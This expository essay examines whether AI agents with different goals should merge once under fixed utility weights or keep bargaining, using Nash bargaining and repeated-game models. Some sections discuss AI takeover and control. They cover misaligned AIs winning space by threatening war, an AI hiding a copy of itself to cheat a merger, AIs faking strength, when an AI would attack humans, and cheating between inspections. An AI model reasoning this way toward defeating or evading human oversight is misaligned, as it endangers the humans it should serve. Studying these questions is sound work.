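# Settling merger weights once or bargaining continually among separate AI agents

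## Merging AI agents and the bargain over weights

In a merger of AI agents, two or more agents with different goals hand their resources to one successor, which maximizes an agreed combination of their utility functions. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. An agent that maximizes expected utility takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Merging is one of several things very capable AI systems might do if their goals conflicted. They might also fight, divide the resources, or trade with each other.

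A value handshake is an agreement by which AIs with different goals merge instead of fighting. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated it in a post with an AI from Earth that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and an AI from the Andromeda Galaxy that wants thumbtacks. Both know that the Earth AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, so they rewrite themselves as one AI that wants a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. Alexander published the post on April 1 to keep some deniability, according to Issawiki's page *The Hour I First Believed*, which still treats the post as serious.

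If one AI wants to make paperclips and another wants to make thumbtacks, a peace treaty could divide the universe between them and leave their goals unchanged. But some resources are better suited to paperclips and others to thumbtacks, and each AI's share would include some that the other could use better. The AIs could fix this by trading, but each exchange would require them to agree on terms and keep their promises. A merged successor would not need to trade, because it would put each resource to whichever use scores higher on the combined function. Wei Dai, an early proponent of such mergers, suggested that cooperating AIs might find merging more efficient than trading.

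Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example of what agents lose when each pursues only their own goal. Alice controls 10 units of a resource in her territory, and Bob controls 5 in his. Alice's utility equals the number of units that anyone spends on her goal. Bob's has diminishing returns in each territory, so the first units spent there help him most. If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets a utility of 10 and Bob about 3.16. If each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, her utility rises to about 11.3 and his to about 3.85.

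Treutlein also proves a general version. When utilities add up across territories and the limits of what each agent can achieve form smooth curves, agents who maximize different weighted sums of the utility functions always miss gains of this kind. To avoid this, they must all maximize the same weighted sum. Separate agents could in principle do that while keeping their own resources, whereas a merger creates a single successor that maximizes the sum.

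### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

For two agents the combined function is

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the agents' utility functions and w₁ and w₂ are the merger weights, the numbers that multiply each agent's function. Only the ratio of the weights affects what the successor does, so it is convenient to make them add up to 1.

The classic argument for a sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Mongin (1994) gives the theorem with its conditions. The theorem assumes that each individual has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, as does a social planner who chooses on everyone's behalf. This means that their choices among gambles are consistent enough to count as maximizing expected utility. The theorem also assumes that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever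 all the individuals are. Under these conditions, the planner's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' functions, plus a constant.

These conditions alone allow negative weights. Treutlein requires the planner to rank one option at least as high as another whenever every individual does. This stronger condition rules out negative weights.

If the successor takes the planner's place, the theorem provides a strong argument about the form of the combined function but none about the weights. A successor with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 meets Harsanyi's conditions just as well as one with equal weights. Vladimir Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, made this point in a comment on abramdemski's LessWrong post *Complete Class* (2018), writing that the theory "sheds no light on choosing a and b", where a and b are the weights.

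Another difficulty is that utility has no natural unit. Multiplying every value of U₁ by ten leaves the first agent's preferences unchanged but makes its weight count for ten times as much. The agents must therefore fix a scale for both functions before a weight of 0.6 has any meaning.

Rescaling all the agents' utility functions to have the same variance and then adding them up does not always settle the weights without bargaining. Treutlein gives a counterexample in which two players each choose between two actions, and both end up with a utility of 0 without a compromise. The two functions already have equal variance, so no rescaling is needed, and maximizing their sum gives −1 to the first player and 3 to the second. The first player does better by refusing. Treutlein concludes that the agents should choose an outcome that leaves everyone better off and then work out which weights correspond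 to it.

### The disagreement point and the Nash bargaining solution

The outcomes worth choosing lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no agent can gain without another losing. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, ties the frontier to the weights. Critch's players might be two nations, or a couple buying a household robot, who want a machine that acts for both. Plot every pair of expected utilities that some policy for the machine could deliver. Since the machine can pick at random between policies, the points fill a region with no dents in it. At any point on the outer edge one can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it, and the slope of the line gives a pair of weights. So a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes the weighted sum for some pair of weights that are not negative and add up to 1. (Critch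 goes on to reject fixed weights for players with different beliefs, whose best joint policy shifts weight toward the better predictor.)

The agents still have good reason to bargain, but over w₁ rather than over who gets which galaxy. Raising w₁ can only move the successor along the frontier toward outcomes that are better for the first agent and worse for the second, so the agents' interests in setting it are directly opposed.

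How the argument ends depends on what happens if it fails. The disagreement point is what each side gets if they reach no agreement: perhaps a war, perhaps an uneasy coexistence in which each pursues its own goal. Neither agent will accept less than this. The most widely used rule for choosing among the outcomes that remain is the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the outcome that maximizes the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point,

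(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂)

with d₁ and d₂ standing for the utilities at disagreement. Treutlein reviews the axioms behind it. The outcome should lie on the frontier, it should not depend on the scale of anyone's utility function, and swapping the agents' names should change nothing. Deleting options that the agents would not have chosen anyway should not matter either. Only the Nash solution satisfies all of these. The condition about scale takes care of the problem with units, because rescaling U₁ leaves the chosen outcome alone and merely changes the weight that goes with it.

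A model of haggling also supports the Nash solution. In it, two players take turns making offers, and each rejection carries some risk that the talks collapse. As that risk approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution.

Two AIs need not use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains. A variant raises each gain to a power that represents bargaining strength, but the agents can then disagree about the powers. The rival Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have achieved. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* examines disputes over which principle to use when choosing among outcomes that benefit everyone, and warns that developers who train AI systems independently may produce systems that follow incompatible principles.

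### A worked example

Let two agents, A and B, share one unit of a resource, and let each agent's utility be the square root of its share. The first tenth of the resource is then worth much more to either of them than the last tenth. If A gets the share x, the successor maximizes

w√x + (1 − w)√(1 − x)

where w is A's weight. At the maximum, moving a sliver of the resource from one agent's goal to the other's changes nothing, and this happens when

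x / (1 − x) = (w / (1 − w))²

so the shares stand in the ratio of the squares of the weights. Equal weights give equal shares. With w = 0.6 the ratio is 0.36 to 0.16, and A gets about 69% of the resource. A 60% share would take a weight of only about 0.55. Alexander's "60–40 mix" is therefore ambiguous, since it could refer to the weights or to the quantities of paperclips and thumbtacks, and the first reading is worth another 9% of the universe to the stronger side.

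Suppose the disagreement point is a conflict that would leave A with 36% of the resource and B with 16%, and destroy the rest. Their utilities would then be 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Both prefer a merger to the conflict as long as A's share falls between 36% and 84%, which corresponds to weights for A from about 0.43 to about 0.70. This range covers nearly half of the resource. The Nash solution gives A about 61%, with a weight of about 0.56. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives A about 61%, so the choice between the two hardly matters in this case.

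The disagreement point matters much more. If A could arrange for a conflict to leave B with 4% instead of 16%, while A's own fallback stayed the same, the Nash solution would give A about 69% and a weight of about 0.6. A gains eight percentage points only because it could hurt B more in a war, even though neither side fights one. Bargaining theorists use the term "threat point" for a disagreement point that the players have chosen for its effect on the bargain. Treutlein shows that under the Nash solution with a threat point, a player can end up worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals without bargaining.

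### Linear utilities and lotteries over weights

With square-root utilities, the successor's division of the resource changes smoothly with the weights. Suppose instead that each agent's utility equals its share, so that the last tenth of the resource is worth as much as the first. The successor then maximizes wx + (1 − w)(1 − x). Each unit given to A's goal adds w and each unit given to B's adds 1 − w, so A gets everything if w is above 0.5 and nothing if w is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the successor is indifferent between all divisions, and the slightest difference in cost between making paperclips and making thumbtacks would decide the outcome. No choice of weights makes the successor prefer a 60–40 division to all others.

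The frontier is now a straight line, and a weighted sum singles out only its two ends. A proposal by cousin_it under abramdemski's post handles this case with a lottery, in which the merging process randomly chooses the successor's combined function. With 60–40 odds, the successor has a 60% chance of caring only about A's goal and a 40% chance of caring only about B's. Before the draw, A expects 60% of the resource and B expects 40%. The successor is still an ordinary maximizer of a weighted sum, because the draw takes place before it exists.

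The full proposal included an intermediate step in which the successor breaks ties in one function by consulting another. The commenter jessicata doubted that this step was needed, because any point on a flat stretch of the frontier is a mixture of the corners at its ends. cousin_it was thinking of a frontier that curves smoothly away from its flat part, with no corner where the flat part ends, and jessicata accepted this.

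In a later comment, cousin_it expected realistic agents to have more complex preferences than a linear desire for one good. Their frontier would then curve, and the best merger would not need a lottery. That seems right for agents with many different uses for resources. But the stock example in this literature, an AI that wants only paperclips and values the trillionth as much as the first, is closer to the linear case.

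If the agents use a lottery, they have to agree on its odds, so they bargain over the odds instead of the weights. In the same conflict as before, which leaves 36% of the resource to A and 16% to B, but with linear utilities, the Nash solution sets the odds at exactly 60–40 in A's favor. A would prefer better odds.

### Three positions on settling the weights

Critics of merging can fairly object that the agents' interests still conflict, and that AIs able to fight over territory can also fight over weights. Defenders usually accept this but argue that a single negotiation wastes fewer resources and is more stable than endless conflict among separate agents. Separate agents may spend time and resources on getting a larger share for as long as they coexist, including through delay, arming, monitoring and fighting, whereas merging agents do so only once, and afterwards nobody has a separate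 interest in reopening the deal.

Those who accept the reply as it stands favor a one-shot settlement that permanently fixes the weights or the rule for setting them. Others prefer continual bargaining, in which separate agents keep their own goals and resources and renegotiate as issues or circumstances change. They accept the recurring burden of negotiation so as not to stake everything on one agreement. An intermediate proposal is to agree once on a rule that adjusts the weights in response to later events, without renegotiating.

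## The case for settling the weights once

The main argument for settling the weights once is that agents lose value for as long as they stay separate. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) made an early version of this argument by comparing AIs with companies. Two companies that trade must bargain over each deal and enforce the contracts. They also miss some deals that would benefit both, because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, which arise when the people who run an organization do not fully share its owners' goals.

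AIs that trade would face the same costs as the companies, but Dai argued that AIs that merge could escape the agency costs. They would build a successor to maximize a function they had agreed on, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each AI would need to check the successor's goal only once, during construction. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. An existing AI might show its rivals one program and run another, but both sides can watch the successor being built from the start.

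Dai concluded that any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. Minds that cannot merge could instead rewrite themselves to share one utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. But once only two groups were left, there would be no third party to check them, so the process might stop there and the two groups would still have to bargain.

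### Shared values and private information

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) applied similar reasoning to copies of a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human-level abilities in every domain. Copies with the same values could run much more of the economy than any company does now, because they could ask each other for information and trust the answers.

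In the comments on the post, Dai gave the example of a monopolist. If it knew what its product was worth to each buyer, it could charge each one a penny less than that, and every worthwhile sale would go through. But buyers have a reason to understate that value, so the monopolist sets a price that maximizes its profit and loses some buyers who would have paid more than the product costs to make. Two AIs that trade have the same problem. If the thumbtack AI badly needs a particular asteroid, it will hide this from the paperclip AI, which would otherwise raise the price. If the two AIs merged, the parts of their successor would have no reason to hide anything from each other.

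Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, initially doubted that differences in values were the main obstacle to coordination. In Shah's experience, a large company's plan, if it had one, was too big and complex to understand easily. Dai replied that a company whose workers all shared its goals could let each division run like a separate firm, with the chief executive stepping in only when coordination would help. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were a significantly bigger obstacle than the others. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, because the economist Robin Hanson had written that people with perfectly matching values can still coordinate badly, and had not answered when Dai asked what the other factors were.

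A successor spread across many star systems would have to move a lot of information between its parts. Separate agents who trade might need to communicate less, since each can use prices to decide what to produce without anyone knowing the whole plan. Dai recalled that many intellectuals had once expected, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets, and acknowledged that this was a reason for caution about the post's own predictions.

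### One payment instead of many

The case for a one-shot settlement combines these points into an argument with four steps:

1. Agents with different goals pay conflict costs for as long as they coexist.
2. A merger replaces them with a single successor, which has no separate interests to reconcile.
3. Afterwards, nobody has both a reason to reopen the terms and the resources to do so.
4. The agents therefore pay once, when they settle the weights, instead of paying indefinitely.

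Even a small yearly loss adds up. Suppose two separate agents lose 1% of their remaining resources to conflict each year, and negotiating a merger would use up 10% at once. After eleven years the separate agents have less than the merged successor, and after a century they have only 37% of what they started with. But this assumes the yearly loss continues. If they learned to live together without further losses after five years, they would keep 95%, and merging would have left them worse off.

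Some defenders care more about stability than about efficiency. In SayIt's *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and plex, who works on AI safety, discuss the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels in which powerful AIs called Minds look after humans. In plex's view, the Minds have something like a value handshake, and if one of them did something repulsive, the others would unite to stop it. Without shared values, Minds that devoted fewer resources to humans would gradually outcompete those that devoted more.

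This is another disadvantage of staying separate. Competing agents lose the resources they put into rivalry, and they may also have to give up anything they value that doesn't help them compete. However, the Minds in plex's example remain separate and police each other, so the example supports agreeing on values more than it supports handing everything to one successor.

### What each saving depends on

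Conflict costs include negotiating, monitoring, arming and fighting. A merger could reduce all of these, but for different reasons.

**Negotiating.** Separate agents who live in peace still have to agree on each exchange and on who gets each newly discovered resource. A merged successor can settle these questions by consulting its combined utility function. This works only if the function covers situations that nobody foresaw when the agents chose the weights. In theory a utility function ranks every possible outcome, but one that AIs write in practice might have gaps, and the original agents would no longer be there to negotiate over them.

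The agents would also have to agree on whose predictions the successor should use. Dai suggested averaging their beliefs along with their utility functions, but Critch's objection to fixed weights for agents with different beliefs applies to this proposal.

Agents can stop watching each other only if their separate interests have really ended. A commenter on the 2017 LessWrong post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* proposed that two AIs could bargain over the design of a joint AI, build it in a place they both monitor, gradually transfer all their resources to it, and then shut down. The commenter thought the AIs could design the process so that any deviation by one would help the other. Another commenter pointed out that one AI could cheat by staying on while the other shut down. If an AI could hide a copy of itself or some of its resources, the successor would have to keep looking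 for them.

Rival AIs have reasons to improve themselves quickly, even at considerable risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Self-improvement races* compares this to an arms race between groups of humans. Each AI can raise its chance of winning by taking risks, but hasty changes may alter its goals, and the race as a whole can lead to unintended outcomes with near certainty. AIs that merge have no reason to race against each other, and Alexander counts their successor's ability to present a united front to a third party as another advantage. The successor may still need to arm against outsiders, so how much merging reduces arming depends on how many rivals join.

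Avoiding war is potentially the largest benefit of settling the weights once. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes Alexander on the risks of a war between superintelligences. Either side could lose everything, the winner might be left too weak to resist a third party, and a losing AI might destroy the universe to thwart its conqueror. Alexander adds that if both sides could predict the outcome, there would be little point in fighting.

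But any lasting agreement, including a peace treaty between separate AIs, would prevent these losses. Avoiding war is therefore a strong reason to settle, but only a weak reason to do so by merging. To show that a merger is better than a treaty, its defenders have to argue that treaties are more likely to break down, perhaps because a side that expects to grow weaker may attack while it still can. Otherwise they must rely on the smaller savings and on the gains from putting each resource to its best use.

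### Pricing in an arms race

A merger cannot recover the resources the agents put into weapons before they met. If stronger agents get larger weights, each agent has a reason to arm before negotiating.

The commenter who proposed the merger procedure answered that the AIs can predict where an arms race would lead and set the weights accordingly, without having one. If the paperclip AI has a button that could destroy half of what the other AI values, the merged AI will give paperclips more priority, even if nobody presses the button. By the same logic, an AI that could build new weapons gets more weight without having to build them.

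In the earlier conflict with linear utilities, fighting would leave A with 36% of the resource and B with 16%. Now suppose that B could use up 5% of the resource to build a weapon that would halve what A keeps in a conflict, from 36% to 18%. The Nash solution then gives these expected shares:

| Situation | A | B | Used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| B cannot build the weapon | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| B builds the weapon, then they merge | 48.5% | 46.5% | 5% |
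| They merge before B builds it | 51% | 49% | 0% |

In the last case, both agents know that B will build the weapon if they fail to agree. Their disagreement point is therefore the outcome in the row above, and they split the 5% they save by agreeing early. Each gains 2.5 percentage points over that outcome, so the commenter is right that both prefer to skip the arms race.

However, A still loses nine percentage points because of a weapon that does not exist. Another commenter objected that rewarding the paperclip AI for being hard to defeat gives it a reason to make itself harder to defeat, which starts an arms race. Accounting for the potential weapon in the weights answers this objection only once the two sides have met and each can see what the other could build. Before then, B has a reason to become better at building weapons, because A will give up weight in response to that ability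 as well as to actual weapons. If both agents expect to meet a rival someday, both have this reason.

B may also exaggerate. The same critic predicted that weaker AIs would fake their strength, as North Korea had supposedly done by parading wooden missiles, or prolong the talks if they were gaining power. The defender proposed that if A claims a secret advantage, B commits to giving it a larger share if the advantage turns out to be real. Once the AIs agree on all the facts, they will also agree on how a war would go, and can divide what they save by not fighting.

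This may not be enough. A third participant cited the political scientist James Fearon, who concluded that private information and commitment problems are almost the only reasons rational states would go to war instead of reaching a bargain. A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer a deal to conflict but one would later profit from breaking it. This participant suspected that if agents know so little about each other that they sometimes fight, they may also sometimes fail to agree to exchange information. For instance, telling B about a secret weapon could help B defend against it even if the deal fell through. The defender accepted that bargaining between AIs is a very hard problem about which "we know almost nothing".

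Agents could also choose a bargaining rule that gives less credit for threats. A 2022 LessWrong post by Diffractor introduces a "threat-resistant" solution called the ROSE value. But an agent good at making threats would have little reason to accept such a rule, so the agents might have to bargain over the rule before bargaining over the weights.

### The Consensus-1 settlement

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which three AIs reach a permanent settlement. One of them, Elara-3, works for the United States and its allies. The other two, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have goals that conflict with human goals. They control enough conventional and biological weapons to cause immense destruction, although they would probably lose an all-out war. They offer to leave Earth to Elara-3 in exchange for a share of the rest of the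 universe, and the three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space and Agent-4 and Elara-3 25% each.

The weaker side, Deep-2 and Agent-4, therefore gets three-quarters of space by threatening war. Elara-3 accepts this to avoid the deaths a war would cause and because, like the humans it represents, it prefers a smaller share to the risk of losing everything. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of China's leaders.

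To enforce the deal, the AIs design a new AI called Consensus-1, which must run on most of the world's AI chips. Producing suitable chips takes nearly a year. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI, cut the high-speed connections between many of the remaining chips, and conduct intensive surveillance. These measures throw the economy into disarray, but they become unnecessary as Consensus-1 takes over. In later decades, it acts as an impartial arbiter while each AI pursues its goals in its own share of space.

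The scenario fits the defenders' prediction that AIs would accept a large one-time burden to escape a larger recurring one. But it is weak evidence that real AIs would do this, because its lead author thought it also plausible that the deal would break down and lead to a world war, and chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to model. The author had tried an ending without Consensus-1 and run into problems. But the idea of such an AI came from an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and the author was unsure whether the endings were similar because that outcome was realistic or because of a lack of imagination.

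Consensus-1 also enforces a division of resources rather than a full merger, so the three AIs keep their own goals instead of combining them into a weighted sum. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the scenario explained that it would stop Agent-4 from using more than 25% of the resources in space and Deep-2 from using more than 50%, with a robotic police force to deal with violations. The AIs save most of the resources they would have used for fighting and arming, but if Deep-2's territory contains something that Agent-4 could use better, the two still have to trade. Consensus-1 has to keep monitoring them for as long as either would gain by taking more than its share.

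## The case for staying separate and bargaining continually

Defenders of continual bargaining argue that it may become easy enough to be practical, and that it lets agents correct their mistakes. Most of them are discussing human societies, or humans living alongside AIs, and few discuss mergers, so their arguments apply only partly to two AIs deciding whether to merge.

### Bargaining at almost no cost

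The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and a neighbor could strike a private deal that left both better off, without regulation. Bargaining is rarely cheap, because someone has to find everyone the pollution affects, agree on terms with them and enforce the deal. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) point out in slides for *The Coasean Singularity?* that many of these transaction costs are labor costs, so AI may lower them radically.

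In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, imagines that everyone has an AI agent that bargains for them. A delivery truck's agent would see a high price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and would either pay the residents or choose another route. If a neighbor in labor needed to get to the hospital, everyone's agents would drop the price to clear the road.

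Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more guarded in the chapter itself, leaving the net effect on welfare open. They expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting in consumer markets, but also to cause congestion and obscure prices. A commenter on Krier's essay added that some transaction costs are useful, because accepting them shows how much someone wants something. Now that AI can write a customized job application in seconds, employers learn less from receiving one.

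Dai's case for merging began with the costs of trade, so if those costs fall, a merger saves less. In the earlier example with a yearly loss of 1%, the merged successor was about 53 percentage points ahead after a century. If AI cut both the yearly loss and the one-time loss from merging to a tenth, the successor would be only about 8.5 points ahead. It would still take the lead after eleven years, because both losses would have shrunk by the same proportion. More efficient bargaining therefore reduces the loss from staying separate, but that loss may still exceed the loss from merging. Defenders of staying separate need some other advantage, such as keeping options open, to outweigh the remaining loss.

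Krier's agents also have a state above them that enforces contracts and prevents violence, and Krier considers this indispensable. Two AIs without such a state would still have to arm themselves and watch each other, however easily they could negotiate.

Krier does not want agents to renegotiate everything, either. Constant changes to property rights would destroy the incentive to invest, so Krier expects agents to leave the basic rules alone and bargain over things like noise and parking. Someone must also decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet, because that determines who pays whom. The starting division of resources would matter in the same way for separate AIs, and they could fight over it just as merging AIs could fight over weights.

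### Law instead of shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Robin Hanson asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for a place where people valued their skills, sold good things cheaply and did not rob or kill them. They would hardly consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots the same way, because what robots want doesn't much matter if they get it mainly by trading under a law that both sides accept. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that humans have already used trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with people very different from themselves.

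In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) likewise treat disagreement as something to manage. In their view, diverse communities can live together if they follow shared norms of appropriate behavior and resolve conflicts quickly. Once cooperation is stable, people can put the resources they save into innovation. If AIs developed such norms, their yearly losses to conflict would shrink, and defenders of merging could no longer assume these losses continue forever.

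A reply to Hanson on LessWrong, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, accepts that two people rarely benefit from each wanting the same kind of thing for themselves. But it argues that an AI that wanted you to have what you want would, in principle, be far better than one that only traded with you. This is a good reason to give a new AI the right goals, but a weaker reason to merge with an AI that already has different ones, because the merged successor would care about your goal only in proportion to a weight that the other side had tried to bargain down.

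Law also needs someone to uphold it. A commenter on Hanson's post asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and argued that the law must include effective ways to prevent centralized power. Hanson hopes that AIs far more capable than people will respect human property because they use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. If those AIs merged, they would no longer need the law to settle disputes with each other, and humans could lose its protection.

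### Learning, leaving and admitting newcomers

Agents that merge set the weights using what they know about each other at the time. Agents that stay separate can learn more with each deal, because what an agent gives up for something, such as an asteroid, is better evidence of how much it values it than anything the agent says. Krier describes agents that keep learning their users' preferences and adjust the price of noise or electricity within seconds, instead of waiting years for a council vote.

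But agents that expect to bargain again have even more reason to hide what they value, since a seller who gets a high price for one asteroid will charge more for the next. Krier discusses a similar problem among homeowners who can block a building project. Each would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would combine the entries into one offer to the developer. Krier argues that nobody gains by inflating their figure, since everyone gets the same payment. This holds for most of the homeowners, but whoever enters the highest figure could gain by raising it, because the payment has to satisfy them too. Krier would discourage this with a recurring tax on the price each owner claims. When only two AIs bargain, each can always affect the price by exaggerating, and there is no one to tax them.

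Mistakes do less damage when the agents can bargain again. Suppose an agent accepts 40% of the gains from trade when it could have had 50%. If the deal covers one year, the agent can ask for more the next year. If it made the same mistake when settling merger weights, it would receive too little from then on. However, a bad deal over computing power or weapons could weaken the agent in every later negotiation.

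Separate agents can also leave. Krier expects users to abandon providers whose agents serve them badly. Krier also compares the system to a huge number of experiments running at once, and contrasts it with a single central AI whose failure would be catastrophic.

Separate agents can also accommodate newcomers more easily. Hanson's immigrants can join a country by obeying its laws, and the residents need not renegotiate anything among themselves. A merger ends bargaining only among the agents that take part, so if a third AI turned up later, the successor would have to trade with it, fight it, or merge again and bargain over new weights.

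### Coalitional agency

Two AIs could also form a single agent whose parts keep bargaining, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls coalitional agency. In *Coalitional agency*, he treats an agent's goals as subagents that each look after their own interests. Even an unsophisticated subagent might keep its influence after the others become far more intelligent, because it secured that influence earlier. Ngo's examples include a person who respects the wishes of their younger self, and the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since.

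A coalition can agree on a procedure for making decisions instead of a function to maximize. This is useful when the agents cannot foresee every situation they will face. One agent could divide a resource and let another choose a piece, so that neither has to believe what the other claims to want. The agents could also vote, or each take charge of certain kinds of decisions. If they instead create a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, none of them keeps any control once it exists.

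Soon after proposing mergers, Dai (2008) described a related difficulty in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. Two AIs that are rational by the standards of decision theory may refuse to merge into a rational AI, yet agree to merge into an irrational one. A successor that would rather toss a coin to choose between paperclips and thumbtacks than make either one outright would be irrational in this sense, because an expected-utility maximizer never prefers a gamble to every one of its possible outcomes.

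This flexibility has drawbacks. Critch's result implies that when a coalition's members have the same beliefs, any policy that does not maximize some weighted sum of their utilities misses gains they could have shared. Ngo also asks what would make agreements between subagents binding without outside enforcement, since later versions of an agent may want to break costly commitments made by earlier, less informed versions. They might keep those commitments because an agent that breaks its predecessors' promises cannot expect its successors to keep its own. Ngo considers this plausible but speculative, and also worries that a coalition in which many subagents weigh in on each decision could become as dysfunctional as a large organization.

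### How repeated dealing sustains an agreement

If no outsider enforces their deals, separate agents may still keep them for the sake of future ones. Suppose that cooperation is worth g to an agent in each round, and that by cheating once the agent could gain an extra d. If it cheats, the other agent will never cooperate with it again. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values a gain in the next round compared with the same gain now. By cheating, the agent gains d at once but loses g in every later round. Today, that loss is worth

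δg + δ²g + δ³g + … = δg / (1 − δ)

so cheating does not pay as long as

δg / (1 − δ) ≥ d

For example, let g be 1 and d be 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, future cooperation is worth 9, so the agent keeps the agreement. At 0.8, it is worth only 4, so the agent cheats. The threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use similar reasoning to argue that AIs should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. In their model, humans and an AI with conflicting goals each decide whether to attack. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both attack. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, so they fight, although both would do better if neither attacked.

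A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as an exchange of computing power for a vaccine. In the model, each trade gives each side 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking, so both do better by continuing to trade.

This works only if neither side knows when the trading will end. If they knew which trade would be the last, each would attack at that point because it would have no later trades to lose. Expecting this, each would attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the beginning. Even without a known end, a side that expects an attack does best to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AIs could help by signaling that humans intend to cooperate.

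Their model ignores discounting, which they say would generally just mean that the two sides need more trades. But if the sides discount the future too much, no number of trades is enough. With a discount factor of 0.999 per trade, an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000 today. For the series to be worth 5,000, the discount factor must be at least 0.9994. AIs that deal with each other constantly can meet this condition more easily. Sides that trade once a year could discount the future by at most 0.06% a year, while sides that make a trade of the same size every day could discount it by almost 20%.

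There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involved a side that could expect to eliminate the other in a single move.

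### When a single defection ends the game

The condition for cooperation assumes that the victim of cheating survives and can stop cooperating. If one agent can destroy or disarm the other in a single move, the victim can't punish the cheater, which keeps what it has taken.

Suppose an agent gets c in each round if it cooperates. If it attacks, it has a probability p of winning and getting v in each round, and otherwise it gets nothing. Cooperation is then worth c / (1 − δ) and an attack is worth pv / (1 − δ). The discount factor cancels out, so the agent cooperates only if

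c ≥ pv

More patience no longer helps, because an agent that cares more about the future also cares more about owning all of it.

Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40% of the total to each side, so both prefer an equal split. But if one side's chance of winning rose above 62.5%, war would be worth more to it than half of the resources. If trade made both sides richer, so that each half was worth 65% of the original total, that side would prefer peace unless its chance of winning was above about 81%. Trade makes peace more attractive, but in this example a side certain to win would still attack.

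Salib and Goldstein accept that private law rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat humans while losing almost nothing. They think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful, because humans facing defeat could destroy the resources it would otherwise gain. Even an AI that was better than humans at everything could gain by leaving less valuable tasks to them and spending its own time on more valuable ones.

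### Balanced growth and monitoring

Separate agents could try to ensure that no single defection is ever decisive. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers how the United States and China could share future resources without a stronger power to enforce the deal. Both sides would grow in proportion, and if one grew too fast or tried to take more than its share, the other would retaliate. This works only if each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities, growth is balanced so that no single defection is decisive, and both sides care enough about future cooperation.

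How quickly the agents notice cheating matters a great deal. If two agents of equal size agree to grow by 10% per round and one secretly grows by 15%, the cheater is less than 5% larger after one round. After ten rounds it is 56% larger, and retaliation may no longer work.

The United States and the Soviet Union each used satellites and on-site inspections to check that the other was keeping to limits on nuclear weapons. They also limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to retaliation. Forethought suggests that rivals with advanced AI might similarly leave each other a way to disable their capabilities.

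Salib and Goldstein propose legal duties to stop AIs from using their new rights to become too powerful. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own capabilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons and political influence. It could also require them to disclose how they use computing power. A violation might do no immediate harm, so the penalty would depend on how much the violation helped the AI escape control. Humans could also strengthen their defenses, for instance with an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips. Such a system would harm an AI that attacked, even if it could not prevent the attack.

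Forethought warns that such a balance may be too fragile. One side could make a breakthrough between two inspections and pull too far ahead for the other to respond. Even if the balance held and negotiating became easier, each agent would still have to watch the other, stay able to retaliate, and forgo growth that the other could not match.

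## The case for one settlement whose terms adjust

Agents that merge can avoid both fixed weights and continual bargaining by negotiating once over a rule for changing the weights and letting their successor apply it. The weights could depend on how well each agent predicted events, or on what each could get by leaving. The agents could also agree to renegotiate on a set date, or to let a judge cancel a bad deal, but either would bring back some of the bargaining they had hoped to end.

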